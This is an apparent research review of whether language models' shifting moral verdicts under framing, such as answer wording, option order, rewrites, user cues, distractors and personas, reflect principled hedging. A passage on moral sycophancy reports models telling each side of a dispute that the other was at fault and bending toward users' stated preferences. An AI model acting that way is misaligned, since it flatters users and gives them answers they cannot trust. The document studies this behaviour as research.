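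The main results use 18 dilemmas, leaving out two about vets that triggered refusals in some models. Eighteen is a small sample of moral problems, even though each was repeated thousands of times. Huang's confidence intervals reflect this by treating each dilemma, not each reply, as the unit of evidence.

A "yes" answer gives a verdict, but it is also a word and has a place in the order of options. The standard check is to ask "Do you approve?" and then "Do you oppose?", and see whether the answers are opposites. If both prompts end with "yes or no", the word "yes" always comes first, so a model that avoids the word and a model that avoids the first option will fail in the same way. To separate the two effects, Huang asked each question with both "yes or no" and "no or yes".

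The secret from the last section can illustrate the calculation. The percentages are invented, but they reproduce the averages Huang reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off.

| Question | Prompt ends "yes or no" | Prompt ends "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of revealing the secret? | "Yes" in 5% of runs | "Yes" in 27% of runs |
| Do you oppose revealing the secret? | "Yes" in 4% of runs | "Yes" in 24% of runs |

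When the prompts end "yes or no", the model favors revealing the secret in 5% of runs of the first question, where "yes" supports revealing it (p+ = 0.05). It does so in 96% of runs of the second question, where "no" supports revealing it (p− = 0.96). A standard audit would stop after calculating the difference, 0.05 − 0.96 = −0.91, where the minus sign means a pull away from "yes".

In the other two prompts, where "yes" comes second, the difference is 0.27 − 0.76 = −0.49. The tendency away from "yes" is weaker than the −0.91 found when "yes" comes first, so position must have some effect. The effect of the word has the same sign in both orders, while the effect of position changes sign. The average of the two differences is therefore the effect of the word, (−0.91 − 0.49)/2 = −0.70. Half the gap between them is the effect of position when "yes" comes first, (−0.91 + 0.49)/2 = −0.21.

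These are large numbers on a scale that runs from −1 to +1. If a model treats approving and opposing as opposites, its chances of saying "yes" to each add up to 1. For Sonnet 4.5 they add up to 0.09. The exact figure is uncertain because many of its replies didn't contain a readable answer, and only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of four answers were complete.

### Could "no" twice be an honest answer?

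Under this test, hedging could look like inconsistency. Someone torn between two theories might neither approve of revealing the secret nor oppose it, and could honestly say "no" to both questions. Huang assumes the two questions are opposites and acknowledges that yes/no answers can't fully distinguish a neutral respondent from an inconsistent one.

Another set of prompts helps here. They ask the same two questions but tell the model to answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Half of them reverse the meanings of the letters, and the order in which the meanings appear varies too. A neutral model should keep giving the negative verdict to both questions, whichever letter now stands for it. Sonnet 4.5 doesn't. Its pull towards the affirmative verdict is +0.04, with an interval that includes zero, so the double "no" largely disappears when the word does. (Missing replies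 are a problem again, and this estimate rests on 11 dilemmas.)

Huang also tried numerals, symbols and yes/no words in four languages as labels. The labels' effect on verdicts generally grew as they came closer to real yes/no words, and for the tested Claude models it was about zero when the labels were 1 and 2. It is hard to see how a morally neutral attitude would explain that pattern. The gap also doesn't affect the roommate questions much, because a person who must either leave the meeting or stay can't decline to do both.

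### A bias that the standard check misses

With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna has a contrast of −0.08 on the approve/oppose check, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With letters in place of words, it has a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict (interval +0.27 to +0.58). A pull of that size would result, for example, if it approved of a course in 71% of runs when asked whether it approves, and opposed the same course in 71% of runs when asked whether it opposes. Its support for the course would then be 71% by one question and 29% by the other.

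| Model, reasoning off | Yes/no contrast | Share of the word | Share of position | Pull to the affirmative verdict, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

A yes/no question can hide this pull because the affirmative verdict always takes the word "yes". If a model tends toward the affirmative verdict but away from the word "yes", the two tendencies can cancel. It isn't clear whether this happens in Luna. The pull appeared with all five sets of labels that Huang tested this way and at all three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42, so it isn't specific to the letters A and B.

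Luna's pull toward "yes" does depend on the verbs. In a supplementary test, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with pairs closer to the roommate questions, in which each version asks about a different course of action and "yes" endorses it. The pull fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals included zero. So the +0.42 probably reflects how this model handles "approve" and "oppose" more than a general tendency to answer "yes".

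Of the effects in the table, this one is the easiest to defend as a response to moral content. Asking whether someone opposes a plan may lead them to look for objections, and new objections can reasonably change a person's credences. But the two versions tell the same story, their questions differ by one verb, and both questions allow either verdict. If a reasoner had weighed the considerations on each side, its verdicts would not differ by 42 points between the two wordings.

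Luna and Sonnet 4.5 are extreme cases. Huang's main display has 276 estimates of this kind across the 23 configurations, and 139 of them have intervals that exclude zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. After correction for the number of tests, 20 configurations still have at least one bias larger than 0.05. The exceptions are the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, although a model with firm verdicts on all 18 dilemmas would show little bias here even if it were highly susceptible.

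The direction of the position effect varies too. In the yes/no questions, both Gemini models lean towards the first option, while the Claude models with a sizable effect lean towards the last, and a model can switch direction when the labels change. As discussed in the last section, order might carry a little information, because people tend to list the option they favor first. If models were using that information, we would expect them to lean the same way.

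### "Should" and "should not"

The figures for negation are more dramatic but harder to interpret. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, each with four proposals to agree or disagree with. They sampled each combination 30 times and got 39,975 usable decisions. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked at a store that would be easy to rob. The table shows the four proposals for this dilemma, with the rates averaged over all 14. Elkins and Chun count agreeing with a positive proposal or disagreeing with a negative one as endorsing the action.

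| Proposal | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| They should not rob the store | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store | 49% | 61% | 97% |

Across models and dilemmas, the gap between the highest and lowest of the four rates averages 52 percentage points. Random sampling doesn't seem to be the cause, because in a check on some of the models the gap was no smaller at temperature 0 than at 0.7 (0.80 against 0.67, not a statistically significant difference). Hedging by drawing lots would therefore be a poor explanation for this result.

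The four proposals are not logically equivalent once the negative ones are reversed, although Elkins and Chun describe them that way. "They should rob the store" and "they should not rob the store" can't both be true, and both are false if robbing the store is permissible but not required. Someone who holds that view would disagree with both proposals, and the scoring would count those answers as a jump from 0% to 100% endorsement. In the robbery dilemma, US commercial models disagreed with "should" in 60% of replies and with "should not" in 98%. A group that mostly thought the robbery optional would answer this way.

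The proposals about saving the daughter are further apart in meaning. A person can condemn the robbery and still reject the claim that parents should not save their child, perhaps because they hope for some other way to pay, so the 97% in the bottom row doesn't show support for robbery. An uncertain person has extra reason to reject all the strongly worded proposals, which makes these pairs a bad test of hedging in particular.

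The companion paper, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, concedes the logical point about "should" and "should not" and checks how much it matters. Two annotators read 198 replies, including the reasoning that followed each decision. Only one reply took the view that the action was permissible but not required, so this view, though coherent, explains very little of the instability.

The annotators found that 39 of the 102 replies scored as endorsements did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the written reasoning opposed it. After weighting to correct for how the sample was chosen, genuine support for the action was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". The automatic scoring of the paper's 16 models gives about 28% and 42%, a change in the opposite direction. The sample is small, especially for the plain "should" proposals, but it suggests that much of the swing comes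 from models choosing the wrong answer word for a judgment that hardly changed.

The models had to give their decision before their reasoning, which may have made such slips more common. A model that disagrees with "they should not rob the store" and then explains why robbery would be wrong has mishandled a negative sentence, not balanced two moral theories. Its reply is also poor evidence of an unstable moral view, since the view in the explanation may be steady.

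This makes the negation results less useful than Huang's for the question about hedging, although the two agree in places. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest average gap of any commercial model in Elkins and Chun's audit, at 71 points, and is also among the models with the strongest pull away from "yes" in Huang's results. Small differences between models are less reliable, since Gemini 3 Flash has a gap of 0 in one of the two negation papers and 18 points in the other.

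### What the biases leave over

By the argument in the last section, the effects of word and position on Sonnet 4.5 are not hedging. We can calculate the remaining part of its variability from the invented table for the secret case. Support for revealing the secret is 5%, 96%, 27% and 76% across the four forms. The average is 51%, which is the model's leaning after the effects of word and position cancel out.

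That 51% could come from a hedger that picks at random between two theories it finds almost equally credible, a model that follows one theory under which the case is close, or a model with no moral view. Huang's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it never changes the text of a dilemma and so includes no responsiveness test.

Sonnet 4.5 may therefore weigh moral theories sensibly but fail to express the result when it has to say "yes" or "no". Huang's other measurements make something like this more believable, since the model's contrast is much smaller with reasoning on, and its free-text decisions don't depend on an answer word. But with reasoning off, it answers yes/no questions with "no" about 19 times out of 20, so a user learns almost nothing from the answer about any weighing behind it.

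## Do narration, stated opinions, personas and stray details move verdicts, and are they morally irrelevant?

Narration, stated opinions, personas and stray details can all move a model's verdict, but the biggest shifts are not the best evidence against hedging. A model told to play a devout traditionalist should answer like one. If a narrator admits that "this isn't the first time", many moral theories would blame the narrator more. Unlike swapping two options, these changes add or reshape content. We therefore have to ask whether each change is theory-relevant, meaning that some moral theory the hedger takes seriously would give it weight.

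### Retelling the same story

van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of their 2,939 Reddit dilemmas in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged the new versions, which produced 129,156 verdicts. A verdict blames the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asks for more information. It counts as a flip if it differs from the model's most common verdict over three runs of the original post.

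| Type of edit | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Add "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season" | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Add "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retell the post in the third person | 24.3% |

The flip rate for surface edits falls within the study's noise floor of about 4% to 13%, and the paper treats these edits as textual noise. That is slightly too lenient, because a floor based on three runs is too high for judging single flips. A floor suited to single flips would probably be 3% to 5% on average. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface edits, well above even its three-run floor of 3.9%.

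Some of the surface edits weren't trivial, though. One deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image. Adding sentences about things like the weather is a safer test, because no plausible moral theory treats such details as relevant. Edits of that kind flipped 8.1% of verdicts, so a few verdicts in a hundred do seem to depend on morally irrelevant details.

Changes of viewpoint had a much larger effect. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and first-person versions flipped 21.3%. The original posts are already in the first person, so the first-person edit changes the setting instead. It removes every reference to Reddit and replaces "AITA" with "Am I at fault?". The evaluation prompt also changes, and the verdicts get new names.

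So most of the effect doesn't require a new narrator, and some of it may not reflect a change of opinion. On Reddit, "NTA" means that the narrator isn't to blame and the other party is, but one of the first-person prompts in the appendices defines the matching option only as the narrator not being in the wrong. A model that thinks nobody did anything wrong could honestly choose either that option or "no one", and the study would count a switch between them as a flip. If we count only flips between blaming and clearing the narrator, 55% of the viewpoint flips remain, or about 13% of all verdicts on these versions.

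Narrative voice can also carry moral information. A first-person account shows what the narrator wanted and felt. The third-person versions had to use neutral language, which may remove signs of remorse or spite, and virtue ethicists care about motives. In a post about a gaming chair, the edit changed "my ex" to "their partner", and almost everyone would care whether the couple had split up when one of them said "keep the chair". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that such rewrites can subtly change implied agency, intentions or social distance, and that these can matter morally.

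Two reviewers audited 100 of the rewritten posts, answering five yes/no questions about each, including whether the core conflict survived and whether anything had changed that shouldn't have. Both thought the conflict survived in all 100. One saw unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. They agreed on 75 posts, so they flagged 26 between them but only one in common. The paper describes the problems as minor artifacts, such as shifts of tone, and the reviewers passed nearly all the posts overall. But tone helps convey a narrator's attitude, so the audit is better evidence that the rewrites preserved the plot than that they preserved motives.

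### The same text under different instructions

We can avoid these doubts by changing only the instructions and not the post. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with a sample of 1,200 texts, some original and some rewritten. In one alternative prompt, they asked for the explanation before the verdict. In another, they moved the instructions into the system message, a separate block of text that comes before the user's message. In a third, they gave no instructions and used a classifier to infer the verdict from the reply.

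On the original posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, moving the instructions changed 22.5%, and dropping the instructions changed 55.0%. Across the whole sample, the structured prompts produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time, and all three alternatives did so only 35.7% of the time.

The 55% figure is the least informative about hedging. A model given no instructions hasn't been asked for a verdict, so it may reasonably offer advice instead. The classifier also found no verdict in 40% of a validation sample, compared with 15% to 19% for human readers. The effect of explaining first is debatable too, because writing down reasons before judging might help anyone, including a hedger, notice something new.

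Moving the instructions is the cleanest of these tests. The printed prompts define the verdicts a little more briefly in the system message, but the moral content is the same. GPT-4.1, which rarely changes its verdict on a rerun, changed 39% of its verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%, even though no rule for hedging depends on where the instructions appear.

These rates look worse than those for rewritten posts partly because the study sampled the four blame verdicts in equal numbers. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blame the other party, and those are the most stable. The paper's claim that instructions matter more than content is therefore uncertain, though the sampling can hardly explain GPT-4.1's 39%.

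### Opinions and admissions as evidence

Each persuasion edit adds a sentence that should make the narrator look worse or better. In three of them, the narrator expresses guilt, reports that friends disapprove, or admits to a pattern in their own behavior. In the other three, the narrator asserts innocence, reports that friends approve, or describes a pattern in the other party's behavior.

Several of these details are morally relevant on almost any view. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the speaker's character, which matters to a virtue ethicist, and about what will happen next, which matters to a consequentialist. If the other party has "done this kind of thing before", an angry response is easier to justify.

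Friends' opinions may be evidence about what happened, because friends often know details that a post leaves out. Suppose a reader is evenly split on whether the narrator overreacted, and thinks that friends get such things right 60% of the time. If the friends say the narrator overreacted, the reader should become 60% confident of it. This changes the reader's belief about the facts but not their credences in moral theories, so it isn't evidence for or against hedging.

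The models' responses to the damaging cues look fairly sensible. About 6% of verdicts moved from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and about 2% moved the other way. Social disapproval shifted verdicts the most, by 4.3 percentage points towards blame.

The flattering cues are harder to interpret, because they also moved more verdicts towards blame than away from it (1,404 against 938). In one post, the narrator tries to nudge his anxious girlfriend away from caffeinated tea. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

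A defender of the hedging reading could say that his certainty shows a lack of humility, which counts against him under some moral theories. But he was asking whether he had been wrong to question her choice, which he did before writing the post. Still, the edit removed his self-doubt as well as adding a denial, so a reader who judges the whole person has some reason to change the verdict. These flips are therefore weak evidence for or against hedging.

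### Cues that push in both directions

Testing a cue in only one direction can't show whether a model follows the cue or is just disrupted by the extra text. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) therefore run every choice three times: with no cue, with a cue favoring one group, and with the same cue favoring the other.

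In the study's main task, a model chooses which of two groups of one to ten people to save from death. The groups differ in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality. The study also used BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday conflicts between values. Across five model families, cues such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group shifted choices by 15.0 points on the main task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Choices shifted by only 1.1 to 2.5 points when the prompts were rerun without a cue.

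We can use the two cued rates to split the effect into a directed push, which is half the gap between them, and a general disturbance, which is the distance from the uncued rate to their midpoint. The table shows both parts for one extreme case from BBQ and two from a small pilot with GPT-5.2.

| Choice measured | No cue | Cue against it | Cue for it | Directed push | General disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
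| DeepSeek V3.2 picks one of two age groups | 47% | 2% | 95% | +46.5 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 evacuates the wealthier zone first | 14% | 33% | 48% | +7.5 | +26.5 |
| GPT-5.2 treats patients from the bus station first | 47% | 88% | 81% | −3.5 | +37.5 |

DeepSeek follows the cue almost perfectly. In the last row, the prompt includes the chief of emergency medicine's preference for either the patients from the bus station or those who came by private ambulance. GPT-5.2 moves towards the bus-station patients whichever group the chief prefers.

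The directed push could in principle be a response to evidence, since a medical chief may know something about the patients. The general disturbance is much harder to defend this way, because a reasoner who would favor the bus-station patients whichever group the chief preferred should have favored them before learning the chief's view. The uncued prompt already says which patients came by private ambulance and which came on foot, so the models could consider class without a cue. This weakens the possible reply that any stated preference between rich and poor brings discrimination to mind, although some of the models' reasoning does mention fairness when a cue backfires, meaning that it moves the choice away from the option it names.

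The cues about the user's feelings can't justify much movement either. A utilitarian should give some weight to "It would make me really happy if you favored" one group, but far less than to a life, so the cue should only break ties. The groups are equal in 10 of the 100 combinations of sizes. Even if the cue raised the rate of choosing the favored group from 50% to 100% in all 10, the overall rate would rise by 5 points. Emotional appeals and stated preferences each moved it by about 16 points on average.

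With reasoning on, the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play fell by about 65% on the main task, but by only 5% to 26% on BBQ. If the models weighed the user's happiness on principle as a moral reason, we wouldn't expect reasoning to remove so much of its influence.

By contrast, reasoning more than tripled the effect of worked examples when the prompt included three earlier choices that all favored one group. Judging by their reasoning, models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. They were trying to follow instructions, so the effect provides little evidence about how a model weighs moral theories.

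### Unrelated experiences

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used texts and pictures that have nothing to do with the choice, unlike the cues in the last test, which mention it. They took their idea from psychology experiments in which people seemed more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

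The researchers collected 30 short narratives and 30 images, divided equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One pleasant narrative describes a quiet breakfast with the newspaper, and an unpleasant one describes a drunk man grabbing your sleeve outside a train station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from ordinary duties. Each narrative came before a moral scenario, with the word "Later" between them.

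One set of scenarios came from Scherrer and colleagues and included cases with an obvious answer, such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim. The table shows how often models chose the action that follows a moral rule in these cases, averaged over both option orders.

| Model | No added text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
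| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama, a small model. Neutral text also produces about 20 points of Llama's nearly 30-point fall, so most of the effect doesn't depend on unpleasant content, perhaps because the narratives are many times longer than the scenarios. Unpleasant content accounts for the other 9 points. It accounts for the whole effect in Qwen, and GPT-4.1 barely changes.

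Hedging explains these shifts particularly poorly. The main moral theories agree in an obvious case, so even a large change in credences should not change the verdict.

A better explanation is that the models were predicting behavior. The prompt tells a story about "you" and then asks which action you would take. In one trace, Qwen3-4B reasoned that an annoying roommate from the added story might have left the user in a bad mood. A person in a bad mood may well be less likely to help, and a model could predict this without changing its judgment of what is right.

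A second set of questions mostly avoids this problem because it concerns whether someone else's action is wrong. Qwen3-4B put 11.9% of its probability on "It's wrong" with no added text, 16.9% after a neutral narrative and 33.1% after an unpleasant one. A smelly stranger at a station does not seem to make another person's conduct any worse. GPT-4.1 again showed no such pattern, with a slightly higher figure after neutral text than after unpleasant text.

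Shaw and colleagues caution that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. This seems to be a small problem for their mild narratives, except where a character in the added story could be mistaken for someone in the scenario. The more serious limitation is that the large effects come from models with three or four billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

### Playing a part and being asked by someone

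The different ways a persona can enter a prompt have very different implications for hedging. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, told 15 models to role-play 100 characters while answering the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. For each of its 30 items, respondents rate from 0 to 5 either how relevant a consideration such as harm, loyalty or purity is to right and wrong, or how much they agree with a moral statement. Each model answered each item ten times per character, at a temperature of 0.1.

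The study measures separately how much a rating varies when the same character answers again and how much the average rating varies from one character to another. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the typical spread was about 0.01 points within a character and 0.75 across characters. For Grok 4, it was 0.30 within and 0.77 across. Personas therefore shift the two models' ratings by about the same amount, but Grok's ratings vary far more when the same character answers again.

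None of the variation across characters counts against hedging. The model's task is to answer as someone else, so keeping its own ratings would mean failing at the task. One character raised the average rating for authority across models from about 2.6 to 4.6. That shows what the models predict such a character would say, and a model that hedges between moral theories could give the same answer. The questionnaire also measures general attitudes, so it doesn't show what the models would decide in a particular case.

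Other prompts give the model an identity but no outlook. Blandfort and colleagues replaced the usual system message with lines such as "You are a poor person" and found an average shift of about 19 points in the choice of whom to save. With reasoning off, Grok 4.1 Fast saved men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time. Some moral theories allow people to favor their own group, but those theories would let men do so too. The model could still be predicting how men and women actually choose, so this is only modest evidence against hedging.

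A persona can also describe the user. Suppose a retired soldier asks whether a neighbor was wrong to read someone else's mail. The soldier's career isn't a fact about the neighbor, so it shouldn't affect the verdict. If a doctor asks whether she may break a patient's confidence, though, her job does matter, because it gives her special duties. A model that becomes stricter for the soldier is shifting towards the views it attributes to him, which is moral sycophancy. The user-preference cue above comes closest to this, but it is milder than users stating their views over a long conversation.

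### Siding with whoever tells the story

Reddit posters usually want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and models often tell them so. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares models' replies with Reddit users' verdicts and reports that the models wrongly approved of the poster's behavior in 42% of cases on average, with a range from 18% to 65%. This doesn't show that the models favor the poster in particular, since a model that was lenient with everybody would make the same mistakes.

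The benchmark's test of moral sycophancy therefore pairs a post whose author the community cleared with a version of the same conflict from the other party's perspective, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite the benchmark's finding that models affirm both sides in nearly half of cases.

Imagine that Ana threw out her flatmate Ben's old leftovers, and he shouted at her. If a model tells Ana that Ben was in the wrong, and tells Ben that Ana was, it can't be right both times. A model that hedged by splitting its credence between moral theories would split it the same way whoever was typing. Theories that let us favor ourselves don't do much to explain the opposite verdicts, because at most they say that each flatmate was entitled to act as they did, whereas the model told each that the other was at fault.

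The test has two weaknesses as evidence against hedging. A model that never blames anyone will approve of both tellers without favoring either, so the pairs need a third version told by a bystander. Also, people who tell their own side include their own reasons and leave out the other person's. Ben may mention that he had saved the food for his lunch, and Ana may mention the mold. A reader who has only one version should partly believe it, so some shift is reasonable. A cleaner test would give the model one neutral account of the quarrel and vary only a final line, "I am Ana" or "I am Ben".

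### Ranking the evidence

A result counts strongly against hedging if the manipulation is clearly irrelevant on every serious moral theory and its effect is well above noise. The table ranks the manipulations by both criteria together, so a smaller effect can rank above a larger one if its manipulation is more clearly irrelevant.

| Manipulation | Could it matter morally? | Effect | Weight against hedging |
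|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions moved to the system message | No | 22.5% of verdicts flip; 39% for GPT-4.1 | Strong |
| User's preference or feelings | Only as a tie-breaker | About 16 points when choosing whom to save | Fairly strong |
| Same conflict told by the other party | Somewhat, if the facts differ | Both tellers affirmed in nearly half of pairs | Fairly strong |
| Unrelated unpleasant story | Hardly | Up to 30 points in small models, 1 point in GPT-4.1 | Strong for small models, slight for GPT-4.1 |
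| New viewpoint, question and labels | Partly | 24.3% of verdicts flip | Moderate |
| Trivial detail | Hardly | 7.5% flip, a few points above noise | Slight |
| Admissions and friends' opinions | Yes | 10.8% flip | Very slight |
| Instruction to play a character | The task itself changes | Ratings vary by about 0.7 to 1 point out of 5 | None |

The viewpoint edits are the hardest to place in the table. If the new labels and the new closing question cause most of the flips, the result belongs near the top, with the label effects that Oh and Demberg found. If the neutral retelling causes most of them by removing signs of motive, the result belongs near the bottom. An experiment that kept the original posts and changed only the names of the verdicts would settle most of this.

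## Is the instability only what close calls look like?

Close calls explain some of the instability, but not all of it. Models flip more often in cases that are hard for them, as we would expect if order mattered only when the moral considerations were evenly balanced. But some models also flip in cases that are far from ties. In at least one current model, the wording of a question changes the verdict even when the model's own ratings clearly favor one option.

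### A harmless way to break a tie

Suppose a model maximizes expected choiceworthiness, and revealing the secret has exactly the same expected choiceworthiness as keeping it. In the example above, this happens when theory B values revealing at −15. The model still has to answer, but it has no moral reason to prefer either option. If it picks whichever option comes first, its verdict will flip when the order changes, even though it is still hedging perfectly. Ties are therefore an exception to the first premise of the argument above, that a hedger's choice depends only on its credences and the theory-relevant features of the case.

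Close calls can't explain the instability if a hedger picks a moral theory at random, because the probability of each verdict should then be the same in both option orders, even when the hedger's credences in the theories are equal.

Some research methods treat order-following as indifference from the start. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using a set of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to allow for framing effects. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of preferring x to y is

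P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome in half of the pooled replies. The formula then gives the two outcomes equal means, exactly as it would for a model that likes them equally.

The pooled result averages over both orders, so it can't show whether the model followed the order because it had no preference or despite having one. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models are more decisive and more consistent across versions of a comparison, and interpret this as a sign that larger models have more complete preferences, with fewer pairs left unranked. Given this ambiguity, some of the improvement could instead come from a weaker tendency to follow the order.

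*Consistency Is Not Validity* uses a similar convention. A judge model compares two arguments in both orders, and if its preference changes, the training procedure records a tie.

### Flips are more common in uncertain cases

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues separated doubt about a case from sensitivity to the question's wording. Most of their 28 models chose the commonsense action in the obvious scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, which fits the close-call reply. But some models were uncertain even in the obvious scenarios, some of them apparently because of how the question was worded. Whether to run over a pedestrian is not a close call on any serious moral theory, so the reply doesn't explain their uncertainty. These models are now very old, though, so the study's method is more useful today than its results.

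If we pool the answers to all forms of a question, the entropy of the pool is the sum of the two measures: the average entropy within a form and the average divergence between each form and the pool. The model from earlier reveals the secret in 90% of runs when that option comes first and 30% when it comes second. Its pooled answers have an entropy of 0.971 bits, of which 0.675 is uncertainty within each order and 0.296 comes from the change of order. So order accounts for about 30% of this model's apparent indecision, and the other 70% could be hedging or noise.

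The best evidence for the close-call reply comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They ran 200 of their Reddit dilemmas, unedited, 15 times per model. They used 14 of the runs to measure how much the verdicts varied, and counted a flip when the verdict on an edited version differed from the verdict in the remaining run. Dilemmas with more varied verdicts also flipped more often, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The abstract reports higher correlations, from 0.37 to 0.71, but the split-sample figures are safer because no run counts towards both measures.

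They measured variation with normalized entropy, which is 0 when all runs give the same verdict and 1 when they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. If nine runs give one verdict and five give another, the entropy is about 0.4. At 0.4, the fitted probability of a flip was between 35% and 55%, depending on the model. At 0.05, which is lower than the entropy from just one run out of 14 giving a different verdict, it was still 15% to 25%. These probabilities may be somewhat high, since only 12.4% of verdicts on edited posts flipped overall. Even so, they suggest that edits can change verdicts that almost never change on a rerun.

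Those flips should not all count against the reply, for two reasons. Some of the edits, such as an admission of past behavior, can matter morally. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.4, which makes close calls look more settled than they are. If the verdict is a single token, a model that would give one verdict in 80% of runs at temperature 1 would give it in about 97% of runs at 0.4.

How often verdicts flipped also depended on their type. Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped 54.0% of the time and those that blamed everybody 50.6%, compared with 8.9% for those that blamed only the other party. van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to real moral ambiguity, and their results for reasoning models support that explanation. In the 9,831 reasoning traces they analyzed, models tended to recheck their conclusions on the same dilemmas. Verdicts agreed across the three prompt formats only 37.9%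 of the time when the traces showed rechecking under all three, compared with 76.2% when they showed none. Some dilemmas seem to be hard for models in general, and the format matters most for those.

### Susceptibility and decisiveness

Flips could cluster near ties because the language model is indifferent there, or because it has a constant bias that is only strong enough to change the verdict when the options are close. Huang fits a statistical model that estimates how far from a tie the bias can still change the verdict.

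One way to derive it is to suppose that three things determine an answer: the stance θ towards an option, a push from the presentation, and a random disturbance. The push is +m when the presentation favors the option and −m when it favors the other one. The model chooses the option if the sum of all three is above zero. If the disturbance follows a logistic distribution with width s, the probability of choosing the option is

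p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here m is framing susceptibility, or how far the presentation moves the point where the verdict changes sides. Huang calls the width s decisiveness, although a small s means a sharper switch. The table shows the calculation for two invented models on a dilemma with a stance of 0.1, a slight preference for the option.

| Model | Presentation favors the option | Presentation favors the other | Average |
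|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.3, s = 0.2 | σ(0.4/0.2) = 0.88 | σ(−0.2/0.2) = 0.27 | 0.57 |
| m = 0, s = 0.5 | σ(0.1/0.5) = 0.55 | σ(0.1/0.5) = 0.55 | 0.55 |

These two models have nearly the same average, so pooling answers across presentations would make them look alike. Only the second is consistent with hedging, because its odds don't depend on the presentation. It could be choosing at random between two theories, weighted by credences of 0.55 and 0.45.

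A large s doesn't prove that this is happening, though. A model that ignored the case and answered at random would also have the same odds in both forms, and as s grows, the odds approach 50% for every stance. A small s doesn't count against hedging either, because a model that maximizes expected choiceworthiness should switch sharply when a different option becomes the best one. Huang writes that a model with a large s "hedges", but this only means that its answers vary.

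The width s also reflects more than the temperature setting. Every model ran at temperature 1, yet the fitted values of s range from 0.03 to 0.95. Huang checked this on two open-weight models, whose token probabilities can be read directly. The sampled answers closely matched those probabilities, while s was about 0.3 without reasoning and roughly half that with it. So the gradual change from one verdict to the other is already present in the probabilities before a token is sampled.

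A bias of fixed size changes the verdict's probability much more near a tie than in a decided case. At a stance of 0.1, the first model's probability changes by 61 percentage points depending on the presentation. At a stance of 0.9, it changes only from 99.8% to 95.3%. Huang's data show the same pattern, with both forms of a question getting the same verdict in decided dilemmas and different verdicts near the tie. Supporters of the close-call reply are right about this pattern, but a constant bias would also produce it.

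### Three reasons for a small measured bias

The same arithmetic means that a small average bias can have several explanations, and Huang gives an example of each. The table shows the fits for the effect of the answer word, "yes" or "no", with 95% intervals for m.

| Model | Dilemmas near the tie | m | s | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 17 of 18 | −0.03 (−0.12 to +0.09) | 0.30 | Robust |
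| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 3 of 18 | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.00) | 0.05 | Masked by saturation |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | 7 of 18 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.00) | 0.03 | Unresolved |

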